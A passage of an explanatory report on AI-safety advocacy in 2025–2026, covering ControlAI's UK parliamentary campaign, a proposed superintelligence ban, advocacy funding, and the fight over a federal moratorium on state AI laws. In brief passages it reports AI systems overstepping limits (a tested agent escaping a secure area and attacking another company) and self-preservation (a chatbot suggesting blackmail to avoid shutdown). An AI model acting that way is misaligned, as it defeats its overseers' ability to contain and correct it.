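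ControlAI had to defend its own record on this point. Before adopting its current strategy, it ran a campaign against deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone, but also wrote that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns on several subjects to start bringing in funding. Miotti, the group's founder, answered the wider charge of deception with a list of public warnings about extinction going back to 2023. The list shows that ControlAI did not hide its main concern, but not whether people who joined the deepfake campaign knew about it.

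### ControlAI's test in Parliament

ControlAI called its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff email lawmakers they do not know, explain the risk of extinction to those who agree to meet, and ask them to support the campaign publicly. They then look for something each supporter can do, such as speaking in a debate. The British effort began in late 2024 with about three people and no parliamentary contacts.

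By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and had 112 supporters. According to ControlAI, these included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. About half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

The briefings were blunt, but the statement politicians signed was quite moderate, and milder than what ControlAI wanted. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners and AI company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Unlike the international Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, it does not ask for a prohibition. A Labour MP who signed it was asking only for something his own party had promised.

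The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. On January 8 one peer listed the dangers, including machines that would not let people switch them off, and recommended the film *Ex Machina* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On January 29 another peer urged the government to take a lead, and named ControlAI among a growing coalition of experts, companies and citizens (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Other members do not seem to have ridiculed either peer.

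A plain warning can still be inaccurate. The peer in the first debate told colleagues that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei's well-known 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could also mean a permanent dictatorship.

### What 112 signatures are worth

A reader of Alfour's essay went through the list of 112 and counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He pointed to an early day motion of February 3 on the dangers of AI chatbots, which 33 MPs had signed. MPs sign such motions to show support, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. He thought 35 names for a statement critical of AI was not very impressive if a motion about chatbots could get 33.

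The critic also looked up five of the MPs. One, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had made a speech about superintelligence, which relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, one of the testing organizations that Alfour considered a distraction. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images and the climate effects of data centers. He also noted that the House of Lords has little power and debates five to ten subjects every working day.

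Alfour replied that this missed his point, which was that experts had wrongly told him politicians could not hear about extinction. He has the stronger argument on that narrow question, because dozens of politicians from several parties signed a statement that mentions human extinction without becoming laughingstocks.

But in his essay he also criticized everyone who was doing something else. To justify this, he would need to show that blunt briefings achieve more than soft ones, which ControlAI's figures cannot do. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Nobody gave a soft briefing to a similar group of MPs and compared the results. A signature is also not evidence of how much a politician cares, or of whether he would vote against his party.

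Other commenters were more generous, including the head of a French group doing similar work, who found 112 supporters impressive. One skeptic distinguished fake political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from real ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, and thought only the second kind required real persuasion. Alfour answered that he wanted a series of public steps, each harder than the last. That is a sensible plan, and it also lets readers judge ControlAI by what its supporters did next.

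*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, was the most detailed defense of the campaign. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found, and they acknowledged the conflict of interest. They reported that ControlAI had 125 supporters by May 5, 2026, with 93 of them at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses. They compared the campaign with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest.

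ControlAI's figures look less dramatic if one counts only MPs. It had the support of about 46 after 16 months, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that ControlAI considered the closest comparison, won the support of 192 MPs in about five and a half years, roughly the same yearly rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, got 87 in its first year. ControlAI does better when peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included. Matching Zero Hour's pace was still an achievement, because ControlAI started with a much stranger subject, while both other campaigns could build on years of public argument.

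lgonza and the co-author also counted meetings with ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, government records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The authors present this as a measure of how outmatched the campaign was. It also limits what the campaign can tell us about the dilemma. Backbenchers and peers have little to lose by hearing about extinction, and they do not decide policy. Advisers who soften their message are usually trying to keep access to ministers, and ControlAI had hardly any to lose.

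The group has since tried the same method abroad. Its founder reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and more than 90 offices in the US Congress, and that its work had led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Its online tools had also helped people send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. The mass emails seem to have mattered less than the meetings, since lgonza and the co-author credit them with only five to ten of the British signatures.

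### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters did go further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) for a law aimed only at the most powerful systems, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

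ControlAI's campaign was helped in July when OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, Hugging Face. That month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 lawmakers now backed the campaign. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading it, wanted official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. She also wanted serious investment in British AI, which an opportunity-first minister could support.

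On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. It would ban developing superintelligence in Britain, create criminal offenses to enforce the ban, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm added that such bills very rarely pass because they lack government support and parliamentary time. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

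The letter is better evidence than the original statement, because it asked a sitting prime minister for a specific ban that he did not want. Unsurprisingly, fewer people at Westminster signed it than had signed the milder text, but 70 did, probably far more than the February critic would have predicted. The summer's incidents surely helped, though ControlAI can fairly reply that it had a bill and a list of sympathetic MPs ready when they happened.

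The bill was due for its next debate on November 13. That debate presumably did not happen, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described the one planned for November 19 as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, the MP whose one speech the critic had found, was to open it with a call for binding rules and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence".

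Ministers had also changed their position, though not to the one ControlAI wanted. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September that AI agents had done things their operators never intended, but his statement still began with growth and opportunity. Two weeks later Narayan (2026) wrote to a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

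### Bensinger and Alexander on strategic speech

In April 2026 Rob Bensinger, who had long worked on MIRI's public communications, turned the argument about candor into a criticism of the whole community's character. He accused effective altruists of being "extremely strategic and game-playing" about what they said, and singled out Amodei and what he called a cluster of people around Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. He said they played down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, hoping to save their influence for a better moment that never came.

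Bensinger thought this harmed more than the policy debate. He argued that a society works out what is true partly because people blurt out their views or have simple motives, such as making money or winning an election. When specialists adjust what they say to serve a complicated plan, outsiders can no longer tell what the specialists think. He also believed the plan had failed to achieve its own aims, because the experts had repeatedly misjudged what people would listen to. He wrote that governments ban frightening things all the time, and that most people he and his colleagues talked to reacted to AI risk quite sensibly.

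Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that the accusation was false. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and written that the world would probably pause AI development if everyone agreed with him. Amodei had given his 25% estimate and said he wished the world had five or ten more years. Neither had said that everything except a pause was hopeless, because neither believed it. Alexander thought Bensinger was treating a difference of opinion as a cover-up.

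He also argued that MIRI's history was poor evidence that people should say whatever they think. By his account, MIRI introduced the founders of DeepMind to their funders, helped draw Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and spread excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. It also warned that superintelligence might destroy the world, but the warning may have made less of an impression on investors than the excitement did. Alexander wanted people to try many strategies at once, since each was likely to fail. He supported the campaign for a pause in principle but feared that its leaders would use any help he gave them to attack other safety advocates.

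Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought both Bensinger and Alexander had the facts wrong. He wrote that Bensinger had caricatured the Open Philanthropy researchers, who had thought hard about superintelligence for years and had never pressed him to play down his concerns. He agreed that some effective altruists were evasive about their beliefs, but thought Alexander blamed MIRI too much. In his view, Amodei had trouble convincing people mainly because the idea sounds implausible, and most of Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI. Habryka partly defended Bensinger, and thought Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders and the current head of Open Philanthropy, which had by then renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

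Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he intended and for lumping different people together, but stood by much of his criticism of the culture. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. The factual question remained open. Shlegeris asked ChatGPT to search one former Open Philanthropy researcher's writings for signs that she had wanted to play down the risk, and he and Habryka then disagreed about whether it had found any.

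Alexander has the better argument about the named individuals, whose alarming statements are easy to find. But Bensinger's complaint is more convincing when applied to mid-level policy staff. A minister who never reads Karnofsky's blog post won't learn about his fears from an adviser who shares them but talks only about bioterrorism.

### Advising a government one thinks reckless

Advocates can become complicit by softening their message, or by helping a government at all when they believe its policy is dangerous. People raised the second worry about jobs at AI companies too, but government advisers don't usually build anything and mostly provide knowledge and reputation.

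Starmer wanted to test AI before regulating it, so every year of testing by the British AI Security Institute could serve as a reason to put off a law. Alfour argued that if the institute's staff care mainly about extinction, it was wrong to leave it out of their report on AI trends. The public may assume that the government's experts would say so if AI were really dangerous, so on this view their silence made a reckless policy look prudent.

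The defense is that the government would have gone ahead anyway and known less. Ministers were already holding several meetings a week with the AI industry. If everyone who feared superintelligence had refused to work for them, companies would have supplied even more of the advice, and nobody in government could have checked it. One of Alfour's critics similarly wrote that it was still far from clear whether campaigning for a moratorium would do more good than strengthening the institute.

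The best evidence for the defense came on November 30, 2026, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute had written to him the day before, according to Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned in its letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities might outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham said he would publish the letter. He set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said the institute, talks with AI companies and conversations with other leaders had prompted his intervention, and he praised Rishi Sunak for founding the institute.

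Prime Minister Burnham had acted on a warning about loss of control because people inside government gave it to him. This is strong evidence against the idea that advisers only lend a government credibility. It gives less support to soft briefings, since the warning he received was fairly blunt, even if the passages he read out did not go as far as extinction and stressed the experts' uncertainty. He also had other reasons to act. More AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. The four principles also do not have the force of law.

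An adviser's ability to limit the damage, rather than lend it credibility, seems to depend largely on whether he can deliver bad news and have it heard by people other than the officials he advises. The institute could do both in November 2026. CAISI had a more awkward job from the start because it had a duty to resist foreign regulation of American AI. An adviser there who believed such regulation was needed would be helping to prevent it, however frank he was with his superiors.

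## From May 2025: what philanthropists would and would not fund

In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying group, was running out of donors. It had spent almost two years bluntly warning Congress that AI could cause a catastrophe and asking for strong laws to prevent one. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. It did not find the money and closed, which started an argument about what the field's donors were willing to fund.

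### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the center in June 2023. Much of that team left after the center hired its first professionals the following winter, and the center did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. With an average of about six full-time employees, it held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI might threaten public safety on a catastrophic scale. He estimated that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

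The center also wrote a complete bill, the Responsible AI Act, to give Congress something concrete to discuss. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to pay private auditors to examine those systems. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a release, a power that Biden's executive order never gave officials. People could have sued together after an AI disaster that did at least $1 billion of damage. The center wanted the government to be able to order a pause, though it did not ask for one. Although the center was frank about the danger of AI, in April 2025 it rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, who were in power. The new version gave more of the work to private auditors and less to officials.

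The effect of the meetings is harder to judge. By Green-Lowe's account, three congressional offices accepted the center's changes to their draft bills, for example to keep safety officials financially independent. He did not name the offices, since doing so would have seriously breached Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes mattered. None of the bills passed, in a Congress that passed very little. The center was also the only listed supporter of a bill that would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe found this "pretty insane", which was a reasonable reaction given that much of the field claimed to be worried about engineered pathogens.

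The immediate reason for the closure was that most of the donors who had eagerly given six-figure sums in 2024 said no in 2025. Former staff acknowledged that the center had given donors reasons to refuse. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. One person who left had stopped expecting Congress to pass a significant AI law within a few years, and was not excited about the team either. Green-Lowe had been doing at least three jobs, and until October 2024 he wrote all the funding applications himself.

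The funders' views are known mostly second-hand. People who knew the funders told former staff that the center's own failings had mattered more than any general objection to advocacy, and other advocacy groups had kept going without obvious trouble. One former employee, who had assumed that funders opposed advocacy, came to think that most would pay for it, but only if a group had exceptional leaders and staff with long experience in Congress or in AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, had backed the center several times. Nobody who discussed the closure with him thought that the center had done more harm than good.

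### Counting researchers and advocates

Former staff saw the closure as part of a pattern in which donors paid many people to work out what governments should do about AI, but very few to persuade governments to do it. The former staff estimated that at least three people, and perhaps five, did research on AI governance for every one who worked in advocacy. With technical researchers included, they put the ratio at about thirteen to one.

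The funding estimate was based on published grants. Less than 2% of the money seemed to go to direct advocacy, meaning work that makes the case for particular policies to lawmakers. The published data exclude private donors, and some funders don't publish all their grants, with political work among the likeliest omissions. Allowing for these gaps, the former employee was 90% confident that the true share lay between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the funders suggested 2.5% as a best guess, which is the source of the often repeated figure of "less than 3%". If total spending on AI safety is perhaps $800 million a year, 2.5% would be about $20 million.

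These numbers show that research got much more money than lobbying, but not how much more. The former employee put total spending between $400 million and $2 billion, and advocacy could have received anywhere from $4 million to $300 million a year. The result also depends on how advocacy is defined. RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology do research but also brief officials about it, and a broader definition might at least double advocacy's share. The estimates also came from people who had just lost their jobs for lack of advocacy money.

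A low share may be reasonable, because a bad research grant usually wastes only money, and a young field needs to know what to ask for before it starts asking. The advocates replied that if dangerous systems might arrive within five years, another report that no staffer had time to read would be of little use. Green-Lowe also thought that only Congress could both overrule the largest companies and make rules that would last. Biden's order was in force for less than fifteen months, which supports Green-Lowe's point about lasting rules.

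### Why funders hesitated

The funders' most serious worry was that bad advocacy can do lasting damage. A clumsy group might persuade one party that AI safety belongs to the other, or help pass a flawed law that Congress never gets around to repealing. An office that first hears about AI risk from someone foolish may not want to hear about it again. The former staff accepted much of this. They had courted both parties for that reason, and thought a law could include an expiry date. But they also argued that AI would become a political issue whatever donors did, and that careful advocates might make it less partisan.

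Sacks had attacked the donors despite their caution. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism itself for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). More visible spending might have brought the attacks on sooner. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that the money going to the rival camps had polarized the field, which had undermined policy.

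The journalist Garrison Lovely thought that funders had misunderstood partisanship. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), he argued that when a politician takes up a popular cause, the politician gains and the cause doesn't suffer. President Trump had retreated on tariffs under intensely partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. Lovely wanted funders to support groups on the right as well as the left. His argument is persuasive for late 2026, when strict regulation of AI companies had become popular. But he limits it to issues that voters already care about, so it does not show that funders were wrong in early 2025, when few voters cared about AI.

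Some funders also worried that a mediocre group would "take up too much oxygen", using up a staffer's patience before a better group arrived. The former staff replied that interest in a subject tends to grow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whom they invited to speak at a demonstration of AI risks, went on to attend other AI safety events, but he is only one example and had already proposed rules for AI. The center's own estimate of 20 to 30 minutes a year fits the funders' worry better, since a staffer with so little time will not meet with three groups. But the offices that had never heard of catastrophic risk were not going to learn about it from a better group, because none had contacted them.

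The center also lacked proof that it had made a difference, and when asked, its former staff said they didn't really know whether it had. They had looked at studies of citizens who write to their representatives and found the evidence poor, but they pointed out that companies spend a great deal on lobbying and presumably expect something for it. They argued that funders who wanted concrete results within a year would always prefer a research group, because it can show a finished paper.

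Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had overcome this difficulty in other fields. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists early support for the American campaign to build more housing among the organization's successes. According to the letter, many academics already believed that zoning rules made homes expensive, but almost no organizers or advocates were pressing policymakers about it. Coefficient made small grants to such people, became the young movement's largest funder, and now credits its grantees with new laws in California and New York. The center's former staff wanted something very similar for AI. Funders may have treated AI differently because they thought a failed campaign could leave Washington hostile to the whole subject, whereas a failed housing campaign leaves a city's rules unchanged.

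The same letter suggests a more practical explanation. Coefficient's grantmakers are short of time, and helping to create a new organization takes far more work per dollar than giving more to an existing one. Coefficient also expects to feel a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" toward caution as it handles more money from other donors, which more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million. A protest group that needs a few hundred thousand dollars and might embarrass those donors is therefore a poor use of a grantmaker's time, even if the grantmaker likes the group.

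### What tax law explains

American tax law also encourages donors to fund research rather than lobbying. A research charity is normally a 501(c)(3), so gifts to it are tax-deductible, but lobbying can be only a limited part of its work. Groups that want to spend more than about a fifth of their budget on lobbying usually register as a 501(c)(4), and their donors lose the deduction. If the deduction saves a wealthy donor 35 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift to a research charity costs her $650,000, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $1 million.

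Foundations, employers that match their workers' gifts, and donor-advised funds (accounts that people pay into for an immediate tax deduction and give away from later) often cannot give to a 501(c)(4), or find it complicated. Former staff of the Center for AI Policy, which was a 501(c)(4), estimated very roughly that 38% of American giving passes through these channels. A large organization can avoid the problem by running two linked groups, one for research and education and one for lobbying, but lobbying was most of what the center had to offer.

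The tax rules explain less than they seem to, though. Before it changed its name, Coefficient made large grants to both the research and the lobbying arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that had welcomed CAISI, so it was evidently able to fund lobbying when it chose to. The law restricts appeals for particular legislation, but it lets a 501(c)(3) warn the public about AI, train volunteers, hold public meetings and pay for alarming videos. Vael Gates, who founded a grassroots group in January 2026, reported in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that such groups were "very underfunded" as both kinds of nonprofit. If tax had been the main obstacle, the groups whose donors could claim a deduction should have been much better funded.

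### Where the money went

There was no general shortage. Funders' public statements and grant lists suggest that giving for AI safety was growing very fast:

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
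| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The forecasts for 2026 are rough. Longview doubled the amount it moved in the first half of the year to get its forecast, and Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically. The figures for 2025 are firmer, though Coefficient's figure leaves out grants it does not publish.

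None of these totals separates policy research from campaigning, so the split can only be found by going through the grants one at a time. Coefficient does report that it gave $157 million for technical research in 2025, more than three times as much as the year before and roughly two-fifths of its published total for AI. The letter describes a "diversified approach" with no single theory of how to make AI go well, but it doesn't mention public campaigns on AI.

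Epoch AI, a respected nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, lists its large donations on its *Support us* page. Coefficient gave it $8.5 million in April 2025, and the page lists a further $22.7 million under October 2026. It also lists $600,000 from Coefficient for computing costs alone, which is more than PauseAI had spent in its whole existence, in more than fifteen countries.

Philanthropists who funded policy work often preferred research and meetings. In the fall of 2026, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for ideas on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites applications from "researchers, writers, builders and conveners". An organizer might qualify as a convener, but the foundation was plainly not looking for people to organize mass protests.

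By then some safety donors had overcome the reluctance to fund politics that they had shown in early 2025. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described pro-safety election committees as a major source of funding in that fall's congressional campaigns. The new money went more to candidates and advertising than to local groups.

### The donors who paid for campaigns

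The clearest exception among the funders was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, left it less dependent on the field's usual donors. It gave a fairly large grant to Encode, the youth group, and runs its own campaigns. Recent ones on its website include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and "Protect What's Human". In May 2026 it announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, a separate organization from PauseAI. According to the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), the grant was meant to raise public awareness and involve communities, which a 501(c)(3) may do.

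The institute also paid online creators to make videos. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Six months of that spending would equal what PauseAI had spent in three years. ControlAI also paid to reach viewers. The videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of the program SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

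These numbers are impressive for the money, but a view is weak evidence that someone changed their mind. Hank Green, who makes SciShow, leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us" even after taking the sponsorship, and said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. Exaggeration also attracts views. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it got 10 million views. He based the word on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, but a funder who cares about the field's reputation for accuracy could reasonably be nervous about paying for titles like that.

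Tallinn was the other important exception. He wants governments to be able to restrict AI, and his stated priorities include speed limits on its development, certificates for data centers, and off-switches. His Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several advocacy groups as well as the Center for AI Policy. He gave much less than Coefficient in total, and a campaign he turned down had few other funders to approach.

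Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, were both early investors in Anthropic. Austin Chen, who runs the grantmaking platform Manifund, wrote in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that he suspected both men's fortunes depended heavily on AI. If so, a campaign that stopped AI development would cost them a great deal of money. Tallinn funded advocates for restrictions despite this conflict of interest, so the conflict alone does not explain why pause campaigns had little money. Chen was more worried about a crash in which AI companies lost most of their value and the money for safety disappeared too. One commenter on his questions thought this might not matter much, because safety work would be less urgent after a crash.

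### PauseAI's deadline

In the summer of 2026 PauseAI announced that its money would last until October. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, about a third of the average AI grant on Coefficient's public list for 2025. It had used that money to train volunteers, hold a conference at the European Parliament and help organize a march of several hundred people in London. It wanted $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. With $3.5 million it would also hire five regional organizers and run its first paid campaigns.

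Its British branch was already running out of money. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, and the international organization had paid for everything. Now that PauseAI was becoming a federation, each national group had to find its own money. Joseph Miller, who directs the British group, wrote that the international organization could support it only until the end of June 2026 and that the group had no funding after that. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* praised the group's success with members of Parliament, but complained that the piece had "buried the lede" and asked whether the group really had a month to raise £25,000. On its fundraising page, PauseAI UK said it had enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending.

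Some doubts about PauseAI concerned its relationship to PauseAI US rather than whether movements work. When PauseAI published its appeal, a critic objected that it barely mentioned PauseAI US, with which it shares a name and part of its history. He did not think donors could judge one without knowing what the other had done. PauseAI replied that the two were separate and promised a fuller account. In an earlier appeal, PauseAI US had said that it hoped to act as a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies and was helping to look for funders for a California ballot measure on making AI developers liable for harm. It also wrote that its lobbying and protests had the same goal. This may appeal to donors who want a pause, but it is what donors worried about backlash hope to avoid.

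It is unclear whether PauseAI found the money it needed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was due to announce its grants between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, planned to announce its first grants on October 23. A group waiting for either would have had to commit to salaries before it knew whether it would get a grant.

Grassroots groups in general were still short of money after the deadline passed. On November 25 Gates called their work arguably the most underfunded in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates had a stake in this, because Humans in Control, the group Gates founded, was raising money that fall under a new director and hoped to make AI safeguards an important issue in the 2028 election. Gates also said that organizers who never know whether they can pay next season's salaries get used to planning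 small, and may hold back just when they have a chance to do something ambitious.

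## From May 2025: the alliance with populist conservatives over state AI laws

In May 2025, the same month that the Center for AI Policy announced it was running out of money, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Safety advocates had lobbied against it, but they could not have won without Republican votes. The loudest campaigners against it were populist conservatives, who distrust large technology companies and had turned against the president's technology allies.

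### What the moratorium would have done

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill (Sullivan, 2025). A clause in its section on modernizing federal computer systems would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems. The ban would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. It covered rules on the use of AI in hiring, housing and government benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists a few narrow exceptions, such as laws that make AI easier to adopt and general laws not specific to AI.

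Federal action that blocks or overrides state laws is called preemption. Congress usually preempts state laws by passing its own rules on the same subject, but this bill contained no federal rules for AI companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. Supporters argued that Congress needed time to write one set of rules, and that companies should not have to follow 50 different ones in the meantime. Their concerns were reasonable for the largest states, because a company that trains one model for the whole country has to train it under the strictest state's rules. California could therefore in effect regulate for everyone.

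The Senate's budget rules made a plain ban on state AI laws difficult. Republicans were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, and the Byrd Rule limits such bills to matters of federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a condition on grants. States that regulated AI would lose money from BEAD, a $42 billion program to extend broadband access. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

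The two sides disagreed about how much money was at risk. The bill added $500 million for AI to the broadband program, and on one reading a state that broke the moratorium would lose only its share of that money. The Center for American Progress pointed to a second clause that let officials take back grants they had already awarded, so advocacy groups warned that the full $42 billion was at stake. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that tying the ban to broadband backfired because it gave people with no opinion about AI a reason to object.

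### The conservative objections

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the AI clause. On June 3 she admitted this, called the clause a violation of states' rights, and threatened to vote against the bill when it came back to the House. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously. According to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, she also wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. This was close to the safety advocates' argument.

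Most of the other conservatives had more immediate concerns. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from harms related to AI. The legislature meets only every two years, so it could not have responded soon if Congress had overridden the law. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's bill and his "vision of American AI dominance", but not a provision that took away states' powers. About 40 state attorneys general also objected, as did children's safety groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

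Some objections were religious. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, called trying to build something greater than the human mind one of the most blasphemous things a person could do. People with these beliefs may care more about superintelligence than about children's chatbots, but they object to superintelligence even if it turns out to be safe.

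Bannon, a former Trump adviser, mainly objected to who was in charge of AI. He told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that he was not against AI but against "completely unregulated AI" driven by Sam Altman, Elon Musk, David Sacks and Dario Amodei. He included Amodei even though, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Anthropic head had attacked the moratorium in the New York Times and the White House was reportedly annoyed with the company for lobbying against it.

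Safety groups opposed the moratorium partly because only state legislatures had a realistic chance of passing laws on catastrophic risk. They had other reasons too. Americans for Responsible Innovation listed protecting children and preventing crime as priorities alongside the long-term risks of the most advanced models. The Alliance for Secure AI, new that spring, ran separate advertisements aimed at the left and the right. Peyton Hornberger, its head of communications, sorted AI skeptics' worries into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats.

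### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican critic of the moratorium in the Senate. On June 29, she reached a compromise with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and spare state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, she agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, which needed Cruz's support. The moratorium now seemed to have enough votes to pass.

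At 9:55 that night, two lawyers at LawAI, an AI law research group, published an analysis of the new text. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that it protected the listed laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists from AI imitations, applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. Blackburn had probably agreed to suspend the laws she was trying to save. Even if a court found the laws protected, companies could have spent years suing over the wording. The lawyers added that the new text might endanger general laws that the old text had exempted, such as those on facial recognition.

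Several advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. That morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his podcast, *War Room*, which urges listeners to pressure Republican politicians. Bannon had thought the matter settled, but Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". They and their guests attacked it on air for hours, and Davis later said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times.

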